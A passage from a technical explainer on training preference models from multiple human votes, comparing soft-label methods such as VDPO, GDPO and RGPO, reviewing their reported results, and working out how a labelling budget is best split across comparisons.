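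In practice, training on separate votes can still differ from training on one probabilistic label. If the copies of a comparison end up in different batches, the model takes several steps in opposite directions instead of one step towards 0.6, and it trains on the same text five times per pass. Keeping the copies in one batch avoids this. Separate votes also give a comparison with ten votes twice the weight of one with five.

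The prior can be included in the same way, by adding $c$ artificial votes for each response. Training on the real and artificial votes together gives the loss for the Beta estimate multiplied by $n+2c$, where $n$ is the number of real votes. VDPO leaves out this factor, so the number of votes affects a comparison's target but not its weight. A 1–0 vote therefore counts as much in training as a 600–400 vote, although its target is far less certain. Restoring the factor would create the opposite problem, because one comparison with 1,000 votes would then count as much as about 140 comparisons with five votes each.

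### What Bayesian aggregation adds

Separate votes already provide the vote share, so the Beta estimate only adds a pull towards one half, which is stronger when there are fewer votes. Votes of 1–0, 5–0 and 100–0 all have a vote share of 1, for which no finite lead is optimal. With c = 1, their Beta estimates give leads of 0.69, 1.79 and 4.62.

This advantage disappears if every comparison has just one label, because the recorded winner always gets the same target, $(1+c)/(1+2c)$, or two thirds when c = 1. This is uniform label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces every target of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. Eric Mitchell proposed it for preference data in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). Smoothing gives each comparison a finite optimal lead, which can make training more stable, but it treats contested and clear pairs the same.

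Reliability weights can also move the target to the other side of one half. In the earlier example of one accurate annotator against two weaker ones, A lost 2–1 but had a probability of 0.8 of being the better response. Using 0.8 as $q$ gives A a lead of 1.39. However, 0.8 is the probability that A is correct, as in RE-PO, so with enough votes the probabilistic label becomes a hard one.

### Targets, margins and weights

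The estimate doesn't have to be the target of a cross-entropy loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed lead of $1/(2\beta)$. Cho and colleagues' variant, VIPO, makes this lead depend on the votes:

$$\left(d - \frac{2q-1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With the Beta estimates, VIPO's lead after a 5–0 vote is five times its lead after a 3–2 vote, compared with about six times for VDPO. The two methods differ more as $q$ approaches 1, because VDPO's lead grows without limit while VIPO's never exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. Entering the votes separately works here too, since averaging IPO's losses over the individual votes gives VIPO's loss with the vote share as $q$, plus a constant.

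*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* instead replaces each response's probability in DPO with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. If A is the response with more support, the loss simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,d\big)$$

The method, called GDPO, ignores a comparison with $q = 0.5$. For any higher $q$, it keeps increasing A's lead with no set stopping point, but more slowly when the vote is close.

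RGPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps hard labels and gives contested comparisons less weight. It leaves out annotators who marked a tie and weights the others by their reliability scores. It then calculates the entropy $H$ of the resulting vote shares, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is

$$w = \frac12\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

with λ = 1 by default. If all annotators are equally reliable, votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 get weights of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.88.

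Since $1-H$ is never negative, the weight never falls below one half. In one MultiPref comparison of two answers about keeping food warm, two annotators preferred A and two preferred B, and RGPO named A the winner. With equal reliabilities, the formula gives this comparison 57% of the weight of a unanimous vote, although Huang and colleagues say that such comparisons get minimal weight. They mention in their appendix that the weights are normalised to the range 0 to 1, but don't explain how. If that means stretching the possible values to fill that range, the three weights above become 0.04, 0.36 and 1, which makes the method very different.

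The table below compares these options for the loan responses. The initial push is the size of the loss's slope when both scores are equal, and the final lead is the score difference at which that slope reaches zero. The RGPO row uses the formula without further normalisation.

| Training label | Initial push, 3–2 | Initial push, 5–0 | Final lead, 3–2 | Final lead, 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |
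| Vote share as target | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | no limit |
| Beta estimate as target (c = 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.79 |
| Vote share in GDPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |
| Majority label with RGPO weight | 0.26 | 0.44 | no limit | no limit |

GDPO and the vote-share target initially increase A's lead with equal strength, but their effects differ as the lead grows. If the lead has reached 2 after a 3–2 vote for A, the vote-share target reduces it with a strength of 0.28, while GDPO increases it further with a strength of 0.08. A reward model that should predict how many people prefer A needs that reduction, but a chatbot that only has to pick the more popular response may not.

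The methods also treat ties differently. A target of one half pulls the two responses' scores together, whereas RGPO drops comparisons it classifies as ties. Dropping them discards evidence that two responses are equally good, and it makes people look more decisive than they are, because the model is never trained on a pair whose correct score difference is zero.

### The case for majority labels

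Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that majority labels produce better rankings. Their argument concerns a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Scores fitted to individual votes follow Borda count, which can rank a different response first. In the loan example with the third response C, B came first although 60% of people preferred A to each of the others.

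With majority labels, the scores instead rank responses by their number of pairwise wins, a voting method known as the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner then always comes first, assuming that every annotator ranks all the responses and that each response can have any score. If the majority preferences form a consistent order, the best-fitting score differences are infinite, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

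They also use this result to explain why RLHF works well with single labels. A single label is the majority label of its comparison, so a response that wins all its recorded comparisons comes first. But the recorded labels are only a sample of what people prefer, so their winner may not be the population's. Suppose a different annotator judges each pair of loan responses. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6², or 36%. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% each response wins once and all three scores are equal. With a majority of five annotators for each pair, A's chance of coming first rises only to 47%.

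If a prompt has only two responses, majority labels have no advantage in ranking, and they hide how close the vote was. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this loss with an example in which five people split 3–2. A model that always gives the majority's choice ignores two of the five, so the paper suggests giving that response 60% of the time and the other 40%.

For more than two responses, they propose basing the targets on first choices. The target for A against B is the share of people who rank A first, divided by the share who rank either A or B first. In the loan example it is 0.6. But the target for A against C is 1, because nobody ranks C first, even though 40% of people prefer C to A. These targets reproduce the distribution of first choices, but not always the pairwise votes.

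### Results for vote-based targets

Cho and colleagues tested VDPO and VIPO on the Reddit comments in SHP, treating comment scores as votes. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The in-domain test used 360 Reddit prompts, and a second test used 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The length-controlled (LC) win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers:

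| Model and method | Reddit | Reddit, LC | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, DPO | 42.10% | 28.04% | 32.66% | 24.19% |
| LLaMA 7B, cDPO with ε = 0.3 | 48.36% | 37.95% | 52.12% | 45.21% |
| LLaMA 7B, VDPO | 51.81% | 41.35% | 55.42% | 49.63% |
| LLaMA 7B, IPO | 48.84% | 42.53% | 51.88% | 48.53% |
| LLaMA 7B, VIPO | 49.62% | 47.62% | 51.69% | 49.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 52.88% | 51.84% | 55.92% | 55.88% |
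| Pythia 2.8B, cDPO with ε = 0.3 | 50.63% | 50.65% | 49.61% | 49.83% |
| Pythia 2.8B, VDPO | 53.37% | 52.08% | 57.05% | 56.70% |
| Pythia 2.8B, IPO | 50.89% | 49.59% | 56.35% | 55.99% |
| Pythia 2.8B, VIPO | 54.75% | 53.14% | 56.49% | 56.43% |

The reported standard deviations of the uncorrected win rates are 2.0 to 2.3 points on Reddit and about 1.5 points on AlpacaFarm. These are about what one would expect from the limited number of prompts alone, so they probably don't include differences between training runs.

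With LLaMA, VDPO had a win rate of 51.81% on Reddit, compared with 42.10% for DPO, a difference far larger than the sampling error. With Pythia, the gain was half a percentage point, well within the sampling error. LLaMA had more room for improvement because DPO had made it worse than it was before preference training. The recorded winners' leads over the losers kept growing during DPO training, as expected from a loss without a finite optimum.

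Uniform smoothing fixes that problem without using the votes. With ε = 0.3, it closed 6.3 points of the 9.7-point gap between DPO and VDPO on Reddit, and 19.5 of 22.8 points on AlpacaFarm. Regularisation alone can therefore produce most of the gain. The votes could account for the remaining gaps of about three points, but these are not much larger than the sampling error.

The Pythia results are better evidence for using the votes. Smoothing lowered Pythia's win rate on AlpacaFarm, and VDPO beat cDPO by 7.4 points. But changing c alone moved VDPO's win rate on this test by almost nine points, so small changes in training could also produce a gap of that size. Cho and colleagues also picked c = 1 using the AlpacaFarm results, which gives VDPO an advantage there.

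In the length-controlled results, every LLaMA model in the table, including both vote-based ones, scored below 50% on both sets of prompts. By this measure, preference training made the original model worse, though less so when it used the votes. VIPO also had a slightly lower uncorrected win rate than IPO on AlpacaFarm, although Cho and colleagues say that their methods improved on DPO and IPO across all measures.

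Shuffling the estimated probabilities among the comparisons, while keeping each recorded winner, could isolate the effect of the votes. The model would train on the same mix of strong and weak targets, but a target's strength would no longer depend on how people voted on that comparison. If VDPO did better with the real probabilities, the votes would explain the difference.

In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues used GPT-4's scores for responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, treating a score of $s$ as $2^s$ votes. Scores of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, which gives a target of 0.67. VDPO raised Pythia's win rate on the dataset's own prompts from 50.10% to 57.40%, but these prompts came from the training set. On AlpacaFarm, DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 58.12% against VDPO's 56.55%. The experiment provides little evidence about combining human labels because it used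 none. Closely related models also produced the labels and judged the responses, so the more detailed labels may mainly have trained Pythia to write responses that this judge rates highly.

### When soft targets did worse

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* found the opposite result for cross-entropy targets. The researchers had PaLM 2-L, a large language model from Google, estimate the probability that each response was better. DPO then trained on the more probable winner, while cDPO and GDPO used the probability itself. (Here cDPO has a different target for each comparison, as in VDPO.) The comparison isolates the form of the label well, because all three methods used the same response pairs and the same labeller. PaLM 2-L also judged whether the trained model's answers beat its own:

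| Training data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.90% | 17.20% | 19.30% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.21% | 83.28% | 88.90% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.40% | 74.97% | 77.70% |
| Plasma Plan (everyday planning) | 83.16% | 75.96% | 85.48% |

On Plasma Plan, where many labels indicated only moderate confidence, cDPO did much worse than DPO. The gap was even larger against GPT-4's plans, where the win rates were 35.66% for cDPO, 66.20% for DPO and 72.36% for GDPO. Yet cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two responses PaLM 2-L would prefer.

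A toy problem with 100 possible actions helps explain this. The training data clusters around two of them, a common one with a low reward and a rarer one with a higher reward. The cDPO model learns the preferences accurately, but its most probable action is still the low-reward one. DPO exaggerates the differences in reward, which is enough to move probability to better actions. A chatbot that always picks the most probable next word could have the same problem.

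This explanation is plausible, but the choice of β may account for part of the result. Exaggerating every lead has much the same effect as lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference model. Training with soft targets and a smaller β would show whether the targets themselves cause the problem.

The study can't settle whether human vote shares make good targets, because it used no human voters or judges. A label of 0.7 expressed one model's confidence, and the same model evaluated the result. The conflict with VPO may also be explained by how well DPO worked before the leads were limited. In VPO, DPO had harmed LLaMA, so limiting the leads helped, whereas in this study DPO worked well and limiting them made the results worse.

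### RGPO's ablations

Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with training on equally weighted votes, using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. They also removed or changed individual parts of the method, a procedure known as ablation. These are the results for Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, with every variant after full RGPO changing only the weights:

| Variant | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard |
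|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| DPO without low-confidence annotations | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO without reliability-based labels | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO without weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO (λ = 1) | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| Weight 1 − H, without scaling | 39.06% | 35.54% | – |
| Sigmoid scaling | 39.79% | 37.15% | – |
| Min-max scaling | 41.00% | 37.54% | – |
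| Mean centering | 39.10% | 36.36% | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 39.05% | 36.07% | 44.40% |
| λ = 1.5 | 39.69% | 37.65% | 44.30% |
| λ = 2 | 39.46% | 36.88% | 46.20% |
| λ = 2.5 | 39.01% | 36.40% | 45.30% |
| λ = 3 | 41.85% | 39.08% | 45.20% |

Reliability-based labels alone provided 1.9 of the 2.75 points that RGPO gained in length-controlled win rate. Using the weights without these labels barely changed that measure and lowered the other two.

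The reliability step also removed many more comparisons as ties, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer comparisons than DPO. Its gain therefore can't come from extra data, but it might come from removing close comparisons. The variant without low-confidence annotations doesn't rule this out, because it removed only 4% of the annotations. A better control would remove the same number of comparisons as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest equally weighted votes. Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO shortened each pass through the data by 19%, as expected with 19% fewer comparisons.

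Changing the weights gave erratic results. Using $1-H$ itself as the weight reduces the influence of contested comparisons much more than the standard formula does, and it performed worse than using no weights. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 barely changes the weights, yet the length-controlled win rate rose by 2.7 points, about as much as RGPO's whole advantage over DPO. The paper lists only one random seed, so variation between training runs could account for much of the difference between these variants.

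Results were more favourable in the wider set of experiments, where Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) on two datasets and with two language models. RGPO had the higher score in 32 of 36 comparisons, and they report 15 of these gains as statistically significant. Ten of the 15 were with SimPO, which often trained poorly on its own. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone reduced Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 31.61% to 12.31%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 25.60%. None of the experiments trained on vote shares, so they don't show whether weighting hard labels works better than using probabilistic ones.

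### Judges that predict vote shares

A model that predicts how people would vote could supply probabilistic labels for comparisons without human votes. Li and colleagues trained two such judges, based on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their first method teaches the judge to write down the vote share from ten labels. The second needs only one label per comparison. The judge states a probability $p$ and receives the reward

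$$1-(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the label. If 60% of labels for similar comparisons are 1, the average reward is highest at $p = 0.6$, so the judge has no incentive to exaggerate.

The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues prompted with randomly chosen personas. On 1,000 new comparisons with ten such votes each, the Gemma judge trained with this reward had a mean squared error of 0.076, of which up to 0.025 could be noise in the vote shares. The judge trained on ten-vote shares had an error of 0.097. Temperature scaling, which adjusts an untrained judge's confidence with a single number, had an error of 0.084. It also had the lowest calibration error of all the Gemma methods. Much of the benefit was therefore available without training the judge.

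The two training methods also used different data. One used 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, while the other used reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one label each. It is therefore unclear whether the better score came from more varied comparisons or from the training method.

Li and colleagues tested the Gemma judge on about 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. It agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This suggests that the judge is useful for predicting which response most people prefer. Because the test reduced the votes to a majority label, it doesn't show whether a prediction of 0.6 means that six in ten people would prefer the response.

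### Several reward functions

Even a reward model that predicts a 60–40 split gives A the higher score, and training a chatbot to maximise that score favours A for everyone. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues propose training several weighted reward functions instead. The total weight of the functions that score A higher should match the share of annotators who prefer A. For the loan responses, three of five equally weighted functions would score A higher. The developer can then train a separate chatbot on each function and either let users choose one, show them several answers, or pick a chatbot at random for each request.

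A fairly small number of reward functions can be enough. If each one copied the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the expected squared error with $k$ functions would be $p(1-p)/k$, as for a vote share. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. Real preference data doesn't include anyone's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly matching set of functions is computationally hard in general. Their practical method adds one function at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error.

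They report that the resulting sets match the vote shares better than the best possible single deterministic reward function. This baseline is weak because a deterministic function effectively predicts 0% or 100% for every comparison. For a 60–40 split, its squared error is at least 0.16. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on probabilistic labels can predict 60%, so it would be a stronger baseline for calibration, although it would still provide only one ranking.

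The functions can match the vote shares without representing real groups of people. Without annotator identifiers, the data doesn't show whether the people who preferred a recommendation for the loan question also preferred one for other questions. A function that always prefers recommendations may therefore not describe anyone who voted.

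## Deciding how many labels to buy per comparison

A developer with the money for five labels could buy all five for the loan responses or buy one for each of five different comparisons. The better choice depends on what the labels are for and how much it costs to prepare another comparison.

### Estimating an average

The simplest goal is to estimate how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. A developer picks $n$ comparisons at random, collects $m$ labels for each and averages the vote shares. The share of people who prefer the first model's response, $p$, varies between comparisons with variance $B$. Within a comparison, the vote share has variance $p(1-p)/m$. If $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ and annotators answer independently, the variance of the estimated win rate is

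$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

Extra labels per comparison shrink only the second term, while extra comparisons shrink both. But a new comparison may need a new prompt and new responses. If a label costs 1 and preparing a comparison costs $k$, a budget of $C$ pays for $n = C/(k+m)$ comparisons. The variance becomes

$$\frac{(k+m)(B+W/m)}{C} = \frac{1}{C}\left(kB + W + mB + \frac{kW}{m}\right)$$

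Only the last two terms depend on $m$. Their product doesn't, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{kW}{B}}$$

If this is below 1, one label per comparison is best.

Take $B = 0.05$ and $W = 0.20$, the values for a Beta(2, 2) distribution of preference shares, under which two annotators disagree 40% of the time. Then $m^*$ is $2\sqrt{k}$, so two labels are best if a comparison costs as much to prepare as a label, and one is best if comparisons are nearly free. With a total budget worth 3,000 labels, the standard error of the win rate, in percentage points, is:

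| Labels per comparison | Free comparisons (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.64 |

The error changes little when the number of labels per comparison is near the best value. The clear mistakes are buying five labels per comparison when comparisons are free, which raises the error by a third, and buying only one when comparisons are expensive.

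For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. If a language model answers an existing prompt twice, preparing the pair costs very little compared with labeling it, so $k$ is close to zero. If an expert writes each prompt for $2 and a label costs $0.50, $k$ is 4. Repeated labels aren't cheaper than first ones, because every annotator has to read both responses.

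A small pilot with two labels per comparison is enough to estimate $B$ and $W$. $W$ is half the disagreement rate, and $B + W$ equals $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average preference share. The Japanese listeners disagreed 28% of the time. With that rate and an average share of one half, $W$ is 0.14 and $B$ is 0.11, so one label per comparison is best even at $k = 1$.

### How training a reward model differs

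A reward model also pools evidence across comparisons. If it had a single adjustable number for how much people favour a response that recommends something over one that weighs the options, fitting it would be close to averaging over all pairs of this kind. The loan pair's peculiarities, such as how sensible the recommendation is, affect all five of its annotators, whereas the peculiarities of five different pairs, each judged by one annotator, would partly cancel out.

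In this setting, $B$ measures only the variation that the model can't explain from the text. A better model therefore has a smaller $B$, which raises the best number of labels per comparison if comparisons cost something. At $k = 1$, cutting $B$ from 0.05 to 0.0125 raises the best number from two to four. If comparisons are free, one label remains best however small $B$ is.

The formula leaves out two things that matter in training. The first favours single labels: a reward model has to score responses on subjects it has rarely seen, so new comparisons add useful variety as well as reducing noise. The second favours several labels per comparison, because a large model can memorise single labels, whereas a split vote gives it a moderate target.

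Neither design removes a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for long responses.

### Experiments with a fixed budget

The closest evidence comes from classification, where each example is supposed to have a correct answer. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, derived an upper bound on a classifier's error when the total number of labels is fixed. For $r$ labels per example, the bound is proportional to

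$$\frac{\sqrt r}{1-2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the average probability that the labels give to the wrong answer. More labels per example lower $\beta$, but they also raise $\sqrt r$, because fewer examples remain. For annotators who are right 82.5% of the time, and whose accuracy is known, the factor is 2.37 with one label and 2.38 with two. At or above this accuracy, the bound favours labelling once. At an accuracy of 70%, it falls from 6.25 with one label to 4.34 with five.

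Two annotators with 82.5% accuracy would agree 71% of the time, and agreement in several preference datasets is lower. Repeated labels may still be worse in those datasets, because a design with a smaller error bound can have a larger actual error. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, labelling each item once also gave better results at much lower accuracies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, one label per image gave the best classifier even when only about a fifth of the simulated annotators were always right and the rest guessed. One label per image was also best with real annotations of the objects in photographs, when they fixed the budget at 35,000 annotations and varied the number per image from one to seven.

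These results depend on the training method, which, like RE-PO, estimates annotators' reliability from the model's own predictions and so doesn't need repeated labels. With a standard reliability model, which learns only from the labels, results on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. A developer who plans to estimate reliability with Dawid-Skene therefore has more reason to buy repeated labels.

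Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the trade-off on four language tasks with a budget of 12,000 labels. They compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 examples labelled three times and reduced to a majority label. In a third design, they labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples whose labels the model fitted worst. The scores are averages over the models tested:

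| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat triple labels in all 11 combinations of task and model. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.5 points for the first two tasks, 1.5 for sentiment and 4.5 for question answering, so the consistency is more convincing than any one gap. However, majority labels discard the difference between a 2–1 and a 3–0 vote, and the experiment doesn't show how 4,000 probabilistic labels would have done.

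A study that did train on vote shares, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), found the opposite. It compared two versions of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version was trained on 150,000 examples with one label each. The other was trained on 145,000 such examples and then on 500 examples with ten labels each. With the second version, divergence from the votes of 100 people per test example (lower is better) fell from 0.572 to 0.216, and accuracy against the majority vote rose from 57.8% to 64.6%.

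The ten-label examples came from the same collection as the test examples, while the single labels came from an older dataset, so some of the gain may come from more relevant training examples rather than from the extra labels. Further training on the same 500 examples with only one of their ten labels would have separated the two effects. The gain also depended on how the researchers combined the data. When they shuffled both kinds of example together, accuracy rose only to 58.4%.

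Zhang, Gong and Choi also tried using one number to correct the confidence of a model trained on single labels. In their largest setting, this cut the divergence from 0.80 to 0.32, while further training on the ten-label examples gave 0.18. But they chose that number to match how much people disagreed, so even this simple correction needs some repeated labels.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) includes a simulated regression that estimates how two variables affect a label. Two of its designs use 500 judgments, either to label 500 observations once or to label 100 observations five times. Using human labels alone, the typical error was 3.75 percentage points with one vote and 8.24 with five. Wang and Li point out that these errors aren't directly comparable because the designs estimate different quantities. A plurality of five votes exaggerates the population's leanings, so the true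 effects are larger in the five-vote design (0.34 instead of 0.24 for the strongest). Relative to the typical size of the effects, the errors are about 23% with one vote and 35% with five. One vote still looks better, as the formula predicts when observations are free, but this is a simulation of a different task.

None of these four studies concerns preference learning. A limited search turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that fixes the number of human preference labels and varies how many go to each comparison. Several recent papers study neighbouring choices:

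- *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares rules for choosing pairs at budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons. The best rule changes with the budget. Its 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so the larger budgets must include repeats, but the study doesn't vary them separately.
- *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a budget between preferences and more expensive true outcomes.
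- *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having annotators pick the best of more candidates when human labels are scarce.
- *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) finds that a search model ranks its top results better when a fixed number of labels covers more queries. Its labels come from a language model, and the extra ones mark further relevant passages instead of repeating a judgment.

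The case for mostly single labels in preference training therefore rests on the variance formula and on analogy with classification.

### Purposes that need repeated labels

Test sets often have a fixed number of prompts, so the developer can't buy more comparisons. With 500 prompts and the values of $B$ and $W$ above, the standard error of a win rate is 2.2 percentage points with one label per comparison and 1.3 with five. More labels can't reduce it below 1.0, because the prompts are a sample. If the developer only wants to know how the models compare on these 500 prompts, $B$ doesn't contribute to the error, and five labels reduce it from 2.0 to 0.9.

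Detecting a small difference between models takes a large test set. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains that the required number of judgments grows with the inverse square of the win rate's distance from 50%, so detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 25 times as many as detecting 60%. Repeated labels on the same comparison add less information than this calculation assumes. With the same $B$ and $W$, 5,000 judgments spread over 1,000 comparisons are as informative as about 2,800 judgments of separate comparisons.

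When an annotator judges many items, their labels are also dependent across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for each person's habits across items raises both the budget needed for a significant result and the best number of raters, which rose from 40 to 100 in one case and from 9 to 20 in another. These panels are much larger than the ones preference datasets use.

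Results from different test sets can be compared only if they were aggregated the same way. If 70% of people prefer a model's response in every comparison, the model's average vote share is 70% for any number of labels. The share of comparisons it wins by majority vote, however, is 70% with one label per comparison and 84% with five.

Estimating what share of people prefer one response in a single comparison takes far more labels per comparison than training does. If 70% of people prefer loan response A, it takes about 80 labels to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. Identifying the more popular response can take fewer. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) calculate the smallest odd number of votes that keeps the chance of a wrong majority below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, seven votes are enough if 80% of people prefer A, but it takes about 65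 if only 60% do.

A developer can estimate annotators' reliability by collecting several labels on the same comparison or by using a model in place of the other annotators, but auditing disagreement requires several labels on the same comparison. Two labels per comparison are enough to calculate a disagreement rate, and four let the developer check each label against a majority of the other three.

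### Choosing which comparisons to relabel

A developer can buy fewer labels without changing any majority. If two annotators agree, a third can't overturn them, so the developer needs a third label only after a 1–1 split. With $p = 0.7$, this takes 2.42 labels on average instead of three. Stopping early raises the average vote share from 70% to 72.8%, because unanimous pairs never get a third vote that might disagree. Rates computed from only the first two labels are still unbiased.

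Liao and colleagues go further and cancel planned labels that a model predicts will be in the minority. On two computer vision datasets, they removed over 35% of the repeated labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. The method works well when only the majority matters, but it would distort an estimate of the preference share. If 40% of people prefer B, cancelling half of their labels and a tenth of the labels for A reduces B's share to 27%.

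Other methods try to find the comparisons where extra labels are most useful. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, relabelling the examples that fit the model worst beat relabelling random ones on all four tasks, for example by 57.4 to 55.8 on sentiment. With the same model, labelling 12,000 examples once scored 57.2, so repeat labels gained only 0.2 points. Of the sentiment labels that the model flagged, 57% were wrong. In preference data, a label that contradicts the model may instead reflect a sincere minority opinion.

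For preference data, a natural choice is the comparisons where a reward model predicts a small lead for one response over the other. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and labelled only some of the pairs. Choosing pairs with a small predicted lead produced better chatbots than choosing at random, and choosing pairs with a large lead did worse. A separate reward model supplied one label for each chosen pair. Because that model always gives the same answer for a given pair, the experiment provides little evidence about pairs on which people disagree.

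The advantage can disappear with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods for picking informative comparisons of simulated behaviour. None of them beat random selection on crowdsourced labels. The paper suggests that the crowd may have had several conflicting preferences, which its models couldn't represent.

A small predicted lead can mean that the model had little training data on such responses or that people really are split. New comparisons of the same kind help fill the gap in the data, while repeated labels on one comparison measure how split people are. Evenly split pairs justify only modestly more labels than lopsided ones. To estimate an average over a fixed set of comparisons, the best number of labels for each is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first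 response. This is 0.5 for an even split and 0.3 for a 90–10 split, so the even split should get only 1.7 times as many labels.

### A plan for 10,000 labels

If comparisons are cheap and the main goal is to train a reward model, a developer could divide 10,000 labels as follows:

| Group | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 5,750 | 1 | 5,750 |
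| Random subset | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Close comparisons | 750 | 3 | 2,250 |
| All | 7,000 | – | 10,000 |

The exact numbers are a judgment call, because no experiment has compared such plans for preference data. Before collecting any labels, the developer draws the random subset of 500 comparisons from all 7,000. Four annotators judge each comparison in the subset, and one annotator judges each of the other 6,500, for a total of 8,500 labels.

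The developer then trains a first reward model on the single labels, finds the 750 comparisons with the smallest predicted leads, and spends the remaining 1,500 labels on two more for each. Selecting by predicted lead is safer than selecting by how badly the model fits the recorded label. Selecting by poor fit would favor comparisons with surprising votes, so the first label in each would no longer be a fair draw from the population.

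The random subset gives estimates of the disagreement rate and the reversal rate. If the reversal rate is near 30%, its estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. The agreement rate sets the prior for the single labels. If the subset stays out of training, it can also serve as a test set, and the reward model learns from the other 6,500 comparisons.

With $k = 4$ and the same $B$ and $W$, the formula instead gives four labels for every comparison, and we could estimate the rates from the whole dataset.

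The estimate of the overall reversal rate should leave out the close comparisons, because the developer chose them for being close, which makes reversals more likely. If a new label contradicts the majority in 45% of the close comparisons and 25% of the others, the overall rate is about 27%, since close comparisons make up only 750 (11.5%) of the 6,500 from which the developer selected them. The random subset contains close and other comparisons in roughly these proportions, so its reversal rate would match the overall rate on average. Pooling its 500 comparisons with the 750 close ones would raise the estimate to about 38%.

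Buying more labels for close comparisons would make this error worse, since they would take up a larger part of the pool. Weighting can't correct an estimate from the close group alone, because that group excludes comparisons with large predicted leads. The developer should therefore record why each comparison received extra labels. Otherwise, someone who later finds 1,250 comparisons with repeated labels can't tell which 500 represent the rest.
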